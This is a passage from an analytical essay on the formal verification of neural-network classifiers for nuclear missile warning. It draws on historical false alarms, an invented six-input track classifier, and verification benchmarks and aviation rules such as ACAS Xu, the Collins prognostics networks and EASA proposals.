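For nuclear warning, simulators are likely to be more useful against missed launches than against false alarms. Engineers can model known missiles, launch sites and flight paths, though an adversary may later build a missile they haven't modelled. But "no launch" covers everything else that can reach the sensor, including clouds, fires, satellites, faults and test data. These possibilities can't be listed completely, so a simulator could always be missing some.

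Engineers can also use a second network as the reference for correct behaviour. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a car with a main network that outputs steering commands and another that recognises stop signs. The property to verify is that the main network brakes whenever the other detects a stop sign. Regulators could supply such reference networks for future systems.

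This makes the property easy to write, but the property can only be as good as the reference network. If the training data for both networks lacked a certain kind of cloud reflection, both may label it as a launch, and the proof would confirm that they agree. The paper recommends a different architecture for the reference network, which reduces the risk of shared errors but doesn't fill gaps in shared data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges the same limitation in its own method, which puts a learned model of realistic image changes into the specification.

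A specification could also list conditions under which the classifier must never report a launch, without defining what a launch is. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* recommends such partial specifications, which state necessary conditions for correct behaviour. Property 7 of ACAS Xu has the same form, since it rules out strong turns under one condition without choosing among the other advisories. Known false alarms provide a test of whether such conditions would help.

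### Four false alarms

Each of four well-known false alarms suggests a "never" property that would have excluded it.

| Alarm | Cause | Property | Variables it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960, American radar at Thule, Greenland | echoes from the rising Moon | never report a missile from an echo that takes more than a second to return | echo delay |
| November 1979, American command centre | exercise data in the live system | never report an attack from data that did not come from live sensors | origin of the data |
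| September 1983, Soviet satellite system | sunlight reflected from clouds | never report a launch close to the Sun's mirror reflection | positions of the Sun, the satellite and the cloud |
| January 1995, Russian radar | Norwegian research rocket | never report an attack if a launch matches an advance notice | time, place and direction of launch, and a list of notices |

The Thule station belonged to the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War* explains that the radar correctly detected a large object, the Moon, coming over the horizon where a Soviet attack would appear. The reaction is less certain. Time's *Science* coverage describes a "frantic flap" and bombers waiting on the runways, while other accounts describe officers calmly checking the system.

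Engineers found a reliable fix within weeks. According to *BMEWS*, an account on a website about radar stations, a device called the Moon Gater changed the receiver's frequency every one and a half seconds. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, so it arrives after the receiver has switched. An echo from a missile 5,000 kilometres away takes about 0.03 seconds. The physics of the fix makes sense, but the account's details need some caution because it places the alarm's aftermath at Cheyenne Mountain, a command centre that opened only years later.

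Someone could have written this property before 1960, since astronomers could predict the Moon's position and the US Army had received radar echoes from it in 1946. The designers apparently didn't anticipate that the Moon's echoes would matter for this radar. A rule about echo delay excludes the Moon without excluding a missile in front of it, whereas a rule to ignore anything in the Moon's direction would have created a blind spot.

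On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed hundreds of Soviet missiles, as UPI (2019) recounts. A technician had put a training tape into an operational computer. American missile crews went on the highest alert, and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data had failed to confirm an attack.

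The tape simulated an attack, so any property defined over the data's content that ruled out this alarm would also have ruled out an alarm for a real attack of the same kind.

The origin of the data is a much better variable. For any live data d and any two sets of test data t and t′, the system should satisfy

output(d, t) = output(d, t′),

which means that test data cannot affect the live output. Anyone could have written this requirement in advance. A declassified Pentagon memo in the National Security Archive states the aim in similar words: "to prevent test data from being transmitted as real data".

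This is hard to enforce. If a technician loads a tape where live data should enter, a program may count the tape as live data, and the equation will still hold. So engineers also need to confirm where data come from, for example with a digital signature from each sensor. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report from the US Congress's audit agency, describes a physical fix, an offsite facility for developing and testing software.

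That fix addressed only one cause. The false alerts of June 1980 came from a fault in the equipment that sent warning messages, and GAO expected that better error checks on those messages would prevent a repeat. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) shows that the defence secretary advised President Carter to prepare for another false alert, while trusting "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis.

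**The clouds.** Public accounts of the 1983 alarm, including the explanation that sunlight on high clouds caused it, come largely from retired Soviet officers. A simple property treats the top of a cloud as a mirror. A computer can work out the direction in which that mirror would reflect sunlight, and the angle γ between that direction and the satellite. The property is then:

if γ < γ₀, the output is not "launch".

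The time gives the Sun's position and the orbit gives the satellite's, so the system could calculate γ for every part of the image. Choosing the limit γ₀ is harder, because real clouds scatter light over a range of angles that engineers would have to measure.

The designers might have written at least a rough version beforehand. The Soviet satellites reportedly viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile appeared against dark space, partly to avoid confusion with reflected light. The designers therefore seem to have known about the general hazard but not the conditions in which their precaution would fail.

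The property would also prevent the classifier from reporting a real launch from any missile field in the excluded region. A third label, such as "uncertain", would reduce this problem, because the classifier would no longer have to answer "no launch" when the property forbids "launch". Property 8 of ACAS Xu similarly allows either of two advisories. An "uncertain" label would let officers turn to other sensors, although during an attack it might delay their response.

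A consideration that helps an experienced officer can be dangerous as a fixed rule. Petrov doubted that a real attack would involve only five missiles. Engineers could turn that doubt into a property that requires a minimum number of missiles before the network reports an attack, but an adversary could then avoid detection by launching fewer at first.

In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from a submarine, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently did not reach the radar crews.

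A classifier that detects launches would have been right to report one. The mistake was interpreting the launch as a possible attack, which even a perfect specification of what a launch looks like would not have prevented. A property that compares launches with advance notices would have helped if the system had received the notice, which failed to arrive. Anyone could have written this property, because such notices were already routine. However, it would also let an adversary announce a research launch and launch a missile instead, so engineers would have to add a check on where the rocket is heading.

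### Rules across several sensors

A property specified for the whole warning system might have excluded several of these alarms at once. Seshia and colleagues recommend system-level specifications for perception because engineers can often state what the whole system must do, even if they can't define what its perception network should recognise. Their example is an emergency braking system that must keep a minimum distance from obstacles while the car is moving.

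For nuclear warning, such a property could forbid the classifier from reporting a confirmed attack unless both infrared satellites and radars have detected it. A Senate committee print on govinfo describes the American system of the time as using the same two steps, satellites first and then radars.

This rule would probably have excluded the 1983 alarm, since clouds that reflect sunlight do not look like missiles to a ground radar. It would have excluded the 1979 alarm only if the system checked the original sensor data, because the tape could have simulated both kinds of detection. It would have excluded the 1995 alarm less reliably, because the rocket had both a hot engine and a solid body.

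The rule also delays the warning. Satellites gave about 25 to 30 minutes of warning of an intercontinental attack, according to the National Security Archive, and radars can detect the missiles only later in their flight. A missile from a nearby submarine might leave little time after the second detection. A government that wants to keep the option of launching before missiles arrive might therefore reject the rule, so adopting it is a political decision as well as a technical one.

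Even a correct system-level property doesn't specify the classifier. Seshia and colleagues could derive constraints on a network's inputs from such a property, but they describe those constraints as a guide to where to look for counterexamples, not as a specification for the network.

### The case for partial specifications

Engineers can make a system safer without a complete specification, which is the best reply to the specification problem. The ten ACAS Xu properties covered only a small part of the networks' behaviour, but checking property 8 still exposed a defect. Similarly, a property about Moon echoes would be valuable even if it didn't cover clouds or test data.

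After a false alarm, engineers can replay the recorded data to check that a new version of the classifier labels it correctly, but this tests only one recording. A proof can cover Moon echoes of any strength and at any height above the horizon, if engineers can describe that whole range of inputs.

Proofs are especially useful when a network is retrained, because training it to fix one error can bring back an old one. Engineers could keep a growing list of properties and verify every new version against all of them, so that a verifier could find a counterexample before the version entered service.

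The history of false alarms seems to count against this approach. The alarms were caused by the Moon, a training tape, a faulty chip, sunlit clouds and a research rocket, so adding only the property suggested by the latest alarm would not have prevented the next one. The American and Soviet systems were also separate, so lessons from one might not have reached the other.

However, famous alarms are a biased sample. When a property prevents a false alarm, historians have nothing to record, so the known cases tend to show what existing safeguards missed. After the 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, said that "false alerts of this kind are not a rare occurrence", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. There may have been many smaller incidents, and partial specifications could have prevented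 some of them without preventing the famous ones.

Much of the benefit may come from writing a property rather than from verifying a network against it. If a program can check the property's condition while the system is running, engineers can enforce the property directly. A few lines of code could block any "attack" label that comes from test data, whatever the network's output. The Moon Gater enforced a similar rule in the receiver before the data reached the warning computers. Such rules are easier to check than a neural network and remain in place when engineers retrain it.

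Verifying the network becomes more useful when the system can't check the condition directly. A simulator can label a scene as sunlight on a cloud because it generated the scene, but the warning system receives only the image. Engineers can't write a reliable rule to block such images without first solving the original perception problem of recognising them. They could instead try to prove that the network never classifies any cloud reflection the simulator can produce as a launch. The proof would rule out this known class of error for simulated clouds, but real clouds that the simulator can't reproduce could still cause a false alarm.

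## Classifiers that work on tracks instead of images

The specification problem is worst for a network that takes pixels or radar returns as input. It gets easier if conventional software first turns the raw data into a track and a small network then labels the track. The network's inputs are a few physical quantities, as in ACAS Xu, so engineers can write properties as ranges of speed and altitude. However, a proof about this network does not cover the detection and tracking that produce its inputs.

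### An invented track classifier

The classifier below is hypothetical, and its limits are rough values for a long-range missile. It takes six numbers once per second from a track that combines satellite and radar data.

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| v | speed | 0 to 12 kilometres per second |
| h | altitude | 0 to 2,000 kilometres |
| γ | climb angle | −90 to 90 degrees |
| B | infrared brightness, relative to a reference engine | 0 to 10 |
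| T | time since the heat source appeared (burn duration) | 0 to 600 seconds |
| n | number of objects moving together | 1 to 50 |

The network has two hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and about 3,050 parameters. It scores three labels ("ballistic missile", "space launch" and "other") and outputs the highest-scoring one. None of the labels is "attack", because an object's motion doesn't show why someone launched it.

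A launch property guards against missed launches. It covers every track with

2 ≤ v ≤ 7, 30 ≤ h ≤ 300, 20 ≤ γ ≤ 80, B ≥ 0.5 and 60 ≤ T ≤ 300,

whatever the number of objects. The label must not be "other", because a bright object that climbs this fast after a minute or more of burning is a rocket of some kind.

A ground-heat property guards against false alarms from fires, gas flares and aircraft. It covers every track with

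v ≤ 0.7, h ≤ 15, −10 ≤ γ ≤ 10 and T ≥ 120,

whatever the brightness and number of objects. The label must be "other", because a long-range rocket would be far higher after two minutes.

A monotonicity property compares two runs of the network. Let m be the score for "ballistic missile" minus the score for "other". For any track that the launch property covers, and any n′ ≥ n,

m(v, h, γ, B, T, n) ≤ m(v, h, γ, B, T, n′).

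Under this property, additional objects must never make "other" more likely relative to "ballistic missile". It leaves out "space launch" because many space launches release dozens of satellites, so a large number of objects could reasonably make that label more likely.

Bound propagation with input splitting would suit the launch and ground-heat properties, since there are only six input ranges to divide. The monotonicity property needs two copies of the network, with 200 ReLUs and seven variables in total, but that is fewer ReLUs than one ACAS Xu network has. Judging by the ACAS Xu results, current verifiers would probably settle each query in seconds. They would treat n as a real number, so they could return a meaningless counterexample with 3.4 objects. Engineers could prevent this by checking each whole number separately.

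The launch property also covers impossible tracks, such as one that reaches 7 kilometres per second after 60 seconds. Adding the condition v ≤ 0.1T would exclude average accelerations above about ten times gravity. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verification competition's original file format could not express linear constraints like this, but the 2026 version can.

A proof of the launch property would show that the network, computed in exact arithmetic, never gives "other" the highest score for any combination of six numbers within the limits. It would not show that the network can tell missiles from space launches, or that every missile produces a track within the limits. A missile with a dim engine or an unusually flat path would fall outside them, and an adversary can deliberately build such a missile.

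### Networks that read processed sensor data

Researchers have applied formal verification to several networks of roughly this kind. One of the simplest controls a thermostat. It takes the room temperature and whether the heater is on, has two hidden layers of ten units, and should turn the heater off when the temperature is between 22 and 23 degrees. All three of the conditions that helped with ACAS Xu hold for this network. They make the requirement easy to check but don't ensure that the network meets it. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*, found that the network violates the requirement and computed the full set of inputs for which it does.

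The same paper introduces a sonar benchmark that is closer to warning data. A network with 60 inputs and one hidden layer of 60 ReLUs decides whether an echo comes from a rock or a metal cylinder. The inputs are echo strengths that signal processing has extracted from the recording. Antal and colleagues tested local robustness around four recordings. The network was robust for two of them when every input could change by up to 0.01, and for all four when the changes were 0.001 or less. Exact analysis took between 0.1 and 206 seconds per query. A faster approximate method was inconclusive on three of the four queries at 0.01.

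The echo strengths in this dataset run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.001 is a tenth of a percent of the full range, and real sonar noise could easily be larger. Four recordings are a very small sample. The benchmark shows that verifiers can handle a small sonar classifier. Although that classifier takes only 60 processed inputs, the benchmark tests local robustness and contains no property that describes what a metal cylinder's echo looks like.

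The defence industry is also interested in larger sonar networks. Slides by Johnson describe work with Northrop Grumman, under a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, on the robustness of networks that find obstacles in sonar data for underwater vehicles. Those networks label the parts of a sonar scene, so they are closer to image classifiers than to track classifiers.

Boeing's landing network matches the invented classifier better because its eight inputs amount to two tracks, one for the aircraft and one for a ground vehicle. A simulator labeled each situation by running it to its end. Kouvaros and colleagues tested 50 situations that ended in a collision and 50 that did not. The network's answer was robust for all 50 safe situations, even at the largest input change they tested, 1.5. For the collisions, the number of robust answers fell from 48 at a change of 0.05 to 45 at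 1.5. Some of the changed answers may be correct, because altering the inputs can turn a collision into a near miss.

They also changed one input at a time, to imitate the failure of a single sensor. With a change of 1, errors in the ground vehicle's speed could alter the answer in 3 of 50 collision cases, compared with 1 for each of the other inputs. Designers of a track classifier could use the same test to find which measurements need to be most accurate. But the paper applies the same limit to positions, headings and speeds without giving its units, so the results are hard to compare with the accuracy of a real sensor.

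The American aerospace company Collins Aerospace has gone furthest in turning engineering requirements into properties. Its networks for estimating the remaining life of aircraft components have three kinds of property, according to Ladner and colleagues:

- Robustness properties change a few of the 400 to 800 inputs by 5% to 40% and limit the effect on the estimate.
- Monotonicity properties shift readings by 5% to 20% and require the estimate to move in the right direction.
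- If-then properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range when the inputs lie in certain ranges.

The verifiers proved 45 of the 62 queries and found counterexamples for the other 17. The if-then properties most resemble the launch property because they specify which answers are acceptable. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, classify stability (another name for robustness here) and monotonicity as non-functional requirements, meaning these properties don't specify the correct estimate.

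The Collins team (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) ideally wanted robustness and monotonicity to hold for all inputs. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* checks these properties only around the points of a test dataset, and leaves the justification for this shortcut to future work. A classifier with six inputs might not need the shortcut, because a verifier could divide the whole input range and check each part.

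### Formal methods in European aviation rules

The Collins networks were also the test case for a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates civil aviation. The project's report came out in April 2023. According to the agency's summary, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of key certification objectives, but the tools need further development to handle larger models. The summary also states that the report does not recommend any particular tool. The estimates in the test case support maintenance on the ground, where people have much more time to notice an error than they would during an attack.

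In slides about the project, Cofer (2023) describes its goal as proposing formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance", a way for a manufacturer to show that it meets a requirement. Formal methods have a larger role in the ACAS Xu literature, where Manzanas Lopez and colleagues write that networks which replace collision-avoidance tables can't be certified unless engineers can exhaustively verify that they are safe. EASA, by contrast, appears to treat a proof as one form of evidence among several.

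EASA has since moved from research towards rules, publishing a first proposal on AI trustworthiness on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications that respond to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that it covers AI that assists people and AI that works jointly with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation.

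Formal methods could plausibly become part of these rules. The rulemaking plan, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, is based on the second issue of the agency's guidance on machine learning, which is also the source of the objectives in the Collins project. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* describes a research project that the agency launched to recommend methods and tools for meeting its requirements. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still called the third issue of its guidance "proposed".

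The aviation rules don't apply to nuclear warning, which is a military matter. But a warning classifier that advises officers would resemble the assistance systems in EASA's proposal, so the rules could be a model for combining proofs with tests and human oversight.

### Plausible tracks that are wrong

In a warning system, detection and tracking can go wrong in ways that produce perfectly ordinary numbers.

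The Moon alarm of 1960 probably involved such an error. A radar finds an object's distance from the time between a pulse and its echo. If it sends new pulses before an old echo returns, it can match the echo to the wrong pulse. An echo from the Moon, about 384,000 kilometres away, could then appear to come from an object a few thousand kilometres away. A classifier that received this distance could not detect that the true value was about a hundred times larger.

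Tracking software can also join unrelated detections into one track. If a satellite detects sunlight on one cloud and, ten seconds later, on another cloud 30 kilometres away, software that treats these as one object will calculate a speed of 3 kilometres per second. A single satellite measures only the direction of a heat source, so the software must assume something about the flight path to estimate altitude and climb angle. If it assumes a missile's path and further reflections happen to fit that path for a minute, the track could meet every condition of the launch property, and the proof would then guarantee that the classifier reports a rocket.

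Missed launches can occur in a similar way. If the software never forms a track, the classifier never runs, so the missed launch doesn't violate any of the classifier's properties.

A proof about the last stage still narrows down where an error can arise. If a false alarm comes from a track inside the ground-heat set, the proven network can't have caused it unless there was a rounding or software fault. If the track lies inside the launch set, the network did what the property requires, and investigators can look for the fault in the sensors, the tracking or the property.

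How much this improves the system depends on what causes its errors. If nine out of ten false alarms came from bad tracks, even a perfect classifier would remove only a tenth of them. Nobody outside the warning services knows what share of false alarms actually comes from bad tracks.

### Using sensor errors to set the limits

Engineers can extend a proof to cover ordinary measurement errors by widening its input set. Suppose the errors have standard deviations of 0.05 kilometres per second for speed, 2 kilometres for altitude and 1 degree for climb angle. A margin of six standard deviations lowers the launch property's minimum speed from 2 to 1.7 kilometres per second, its minimum altitude from 30 to 18 kilometres and its minimum climb angle from 20 to 14 degrees. A proof for the widened set covers every rocket whose true motion lies in the original set, as long as the errors stay within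 these margins.

The ground-heat property widens too, to speeds of up to 1 kilometre per second, altitudes of up to 27 kilometres and climb angles of up to 16 degrees. The two sets now overlap in altitude and climb angle, but not in speed. If the standard deviation for speed were 0.11 instead of 0.05, they would overlap in speed too, because the ground-heat set would end at 1.36 kilometres per second and the other would start at 1.34. Some tracks would then have to be labelled both "other" and not "other", so no network could satisfy both properties. Engineers could discover this before training anything, and would know they need a better sensor or weaker properties.

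How often errors exceed the margin depends heavily on its width. If the errors in all six inputs were independent and normally distributed, at least one would exceed four standard deviations in about one update out of 2,600, or about 33 times a day for a single track updated once per second. At least one would exceed six standard deviations about once every 2.7 years.

Real errors tend to include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so these figures are optimistic. Error models also answer only part of the objection about wrong inputs, because they don't cover mistakes in forming the track. If two cloud reflections are joined into one track, for example, the resulting speed isn't the speed of any real object, so a margin for measurement noise can't account for it.

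### When a table or a formula would do

The ACAS Xu networks were trained to imitate a table, and no comparable table for attack warning is publicly known. Such a table would be small enough to build. With 20 values for each of the six inputs, it would have 64 million entries, about half as many as the ACAS Xu table of 2018.

The hard part is deciding what to put in the entries. Designers would need to know how often missiles, space launches and everything else produce each kind of track. Some real data exist, because warning satellites can observe hundreds of space launches and missile tests every year. But there are no data on a large attack or on missiles that have never flown. Designers would also have to set penalties for false alarms and missed launches.

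If someone built the table, a warning centre might not need a network. With three four-byte scores per entry, the table would take up 768 MB, which any modern computer on the ground can hold. The shortage of memory that led to the ACAS Xu networks could affect a classifier on a satellite, but not one in a warning centre.

A formula may be enough for part of the task. Once an object's engine has stopped, its path depends almost entirely on gravity. If r is its distance from the Earth's centre and μ is 398,600 km³/s², the lowest point of its orbit is

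r_min = a(1 − e), where a = 1 / (2/r − v²/μ) and e² = 1 − (r v cos γ)² / (μa).

An object at an altitude of 400 kilometres that moves at 7 kilometres per second and climbs at 25 degrees has an r_min of about 3,200 kilometres. This is well inside the Earth, whose radius is about 6,370 kilometres, so the object must come down. A satellite moving horizontally at 7.67 kilometres per second at the same altitude stays in orbit.

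Warning systems have long used calculations of this kind. The American radars of the early 1960s passed their tracks to a computer called the Missile Impact Predictor, which calculated where each object would land. A neural network trained to make the same distinction would add errors and save almost no time. A system could also enforce the launch and ground-heat properties directly as it runs.

The formula doesn't apply while the engine is burning, which is when infrared satellites give the earliest warning. It also can't distinguish a missile from a research rocket, since both fall back to Earth, although the predicted landing point may help. In these cases a network could combine brightness, burn duration and motion in ways that nobody has written down.

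This creates a dilemma for the track classifier, because a conventional program can apply the rules where they are clear, and a network would add the most in cases that have no clear rule to verify it against. The best reply is that a network could handle the unclear cases while a verifier checks it for properties that a program can't easily enforce, such as monotonicity and robustness to sensor errors. Monotonicity is hard to enforce because it compares two possible tracks, and the system receives only one. The Collins properties suggest that engineers can find such requirements even when they can't specify the correct answer for every input.

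### Radar, infrared and optical data compared

How closely a classifier can meet the three conditions depends on the sensor. The judgements in the table are inferences from physics and research datasets, not descriptions of operational systems.

| Condition | Radar | Infrared satellite | Optical satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few inputs, raw data | no, thousands even for small research images | no, tens of thousands | no, tens of thousands |
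| Few inputs, after processing | yes, about six to twelve numbers for each track | yes for a simple track, but hundreds if the network reads brightness over time | only if other software has already recognised the objects |
| Small network | likely for tracks | likely for tracks, less so for brightness over time | unlikely, because recognising objects is the main task |
| Clear specification | partly, from the laws of motion | partly, but brightness and burn duration depend on the missile's design | hardly, because equipment on the ground does not reveal intent |
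| Errors outside the proof | wrong distances, wrongly joined tracks | reflections, wrong assumptions about the flight path | decoys, camouflage, objects that the software misses |

Radar tracks are the closest to the ACAS Xu inputs because they describe position and motion in physical units. Formulas also work best on these tracks, so a network may be least necessary for the sensor that offers the best conditions for verifying one.

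Infrared data offer a better reason to use a network. Brightness over time can help identify a missile's type, since engines differ in how brightly and how long they burn. Recording brightness once per second for five minutes gives 300 inputs, slightly fewer than in the smallest Collins network. Verifiers could probably prove local properties of such a classifier, but dividing its whole input range would no longer be feasible.

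Optical satellites mostly photograph sites and vehicles on the ground, so they are better suited to finding preparations for an attack than to following missiles in flight. A small network could take processed inputs here too, such as the number of mobile launchers outside their shelters. But today another neural network would probably have to find and count the launchers in the images first. The small network might be fully verified while the network that supplies its inputs has no specification.
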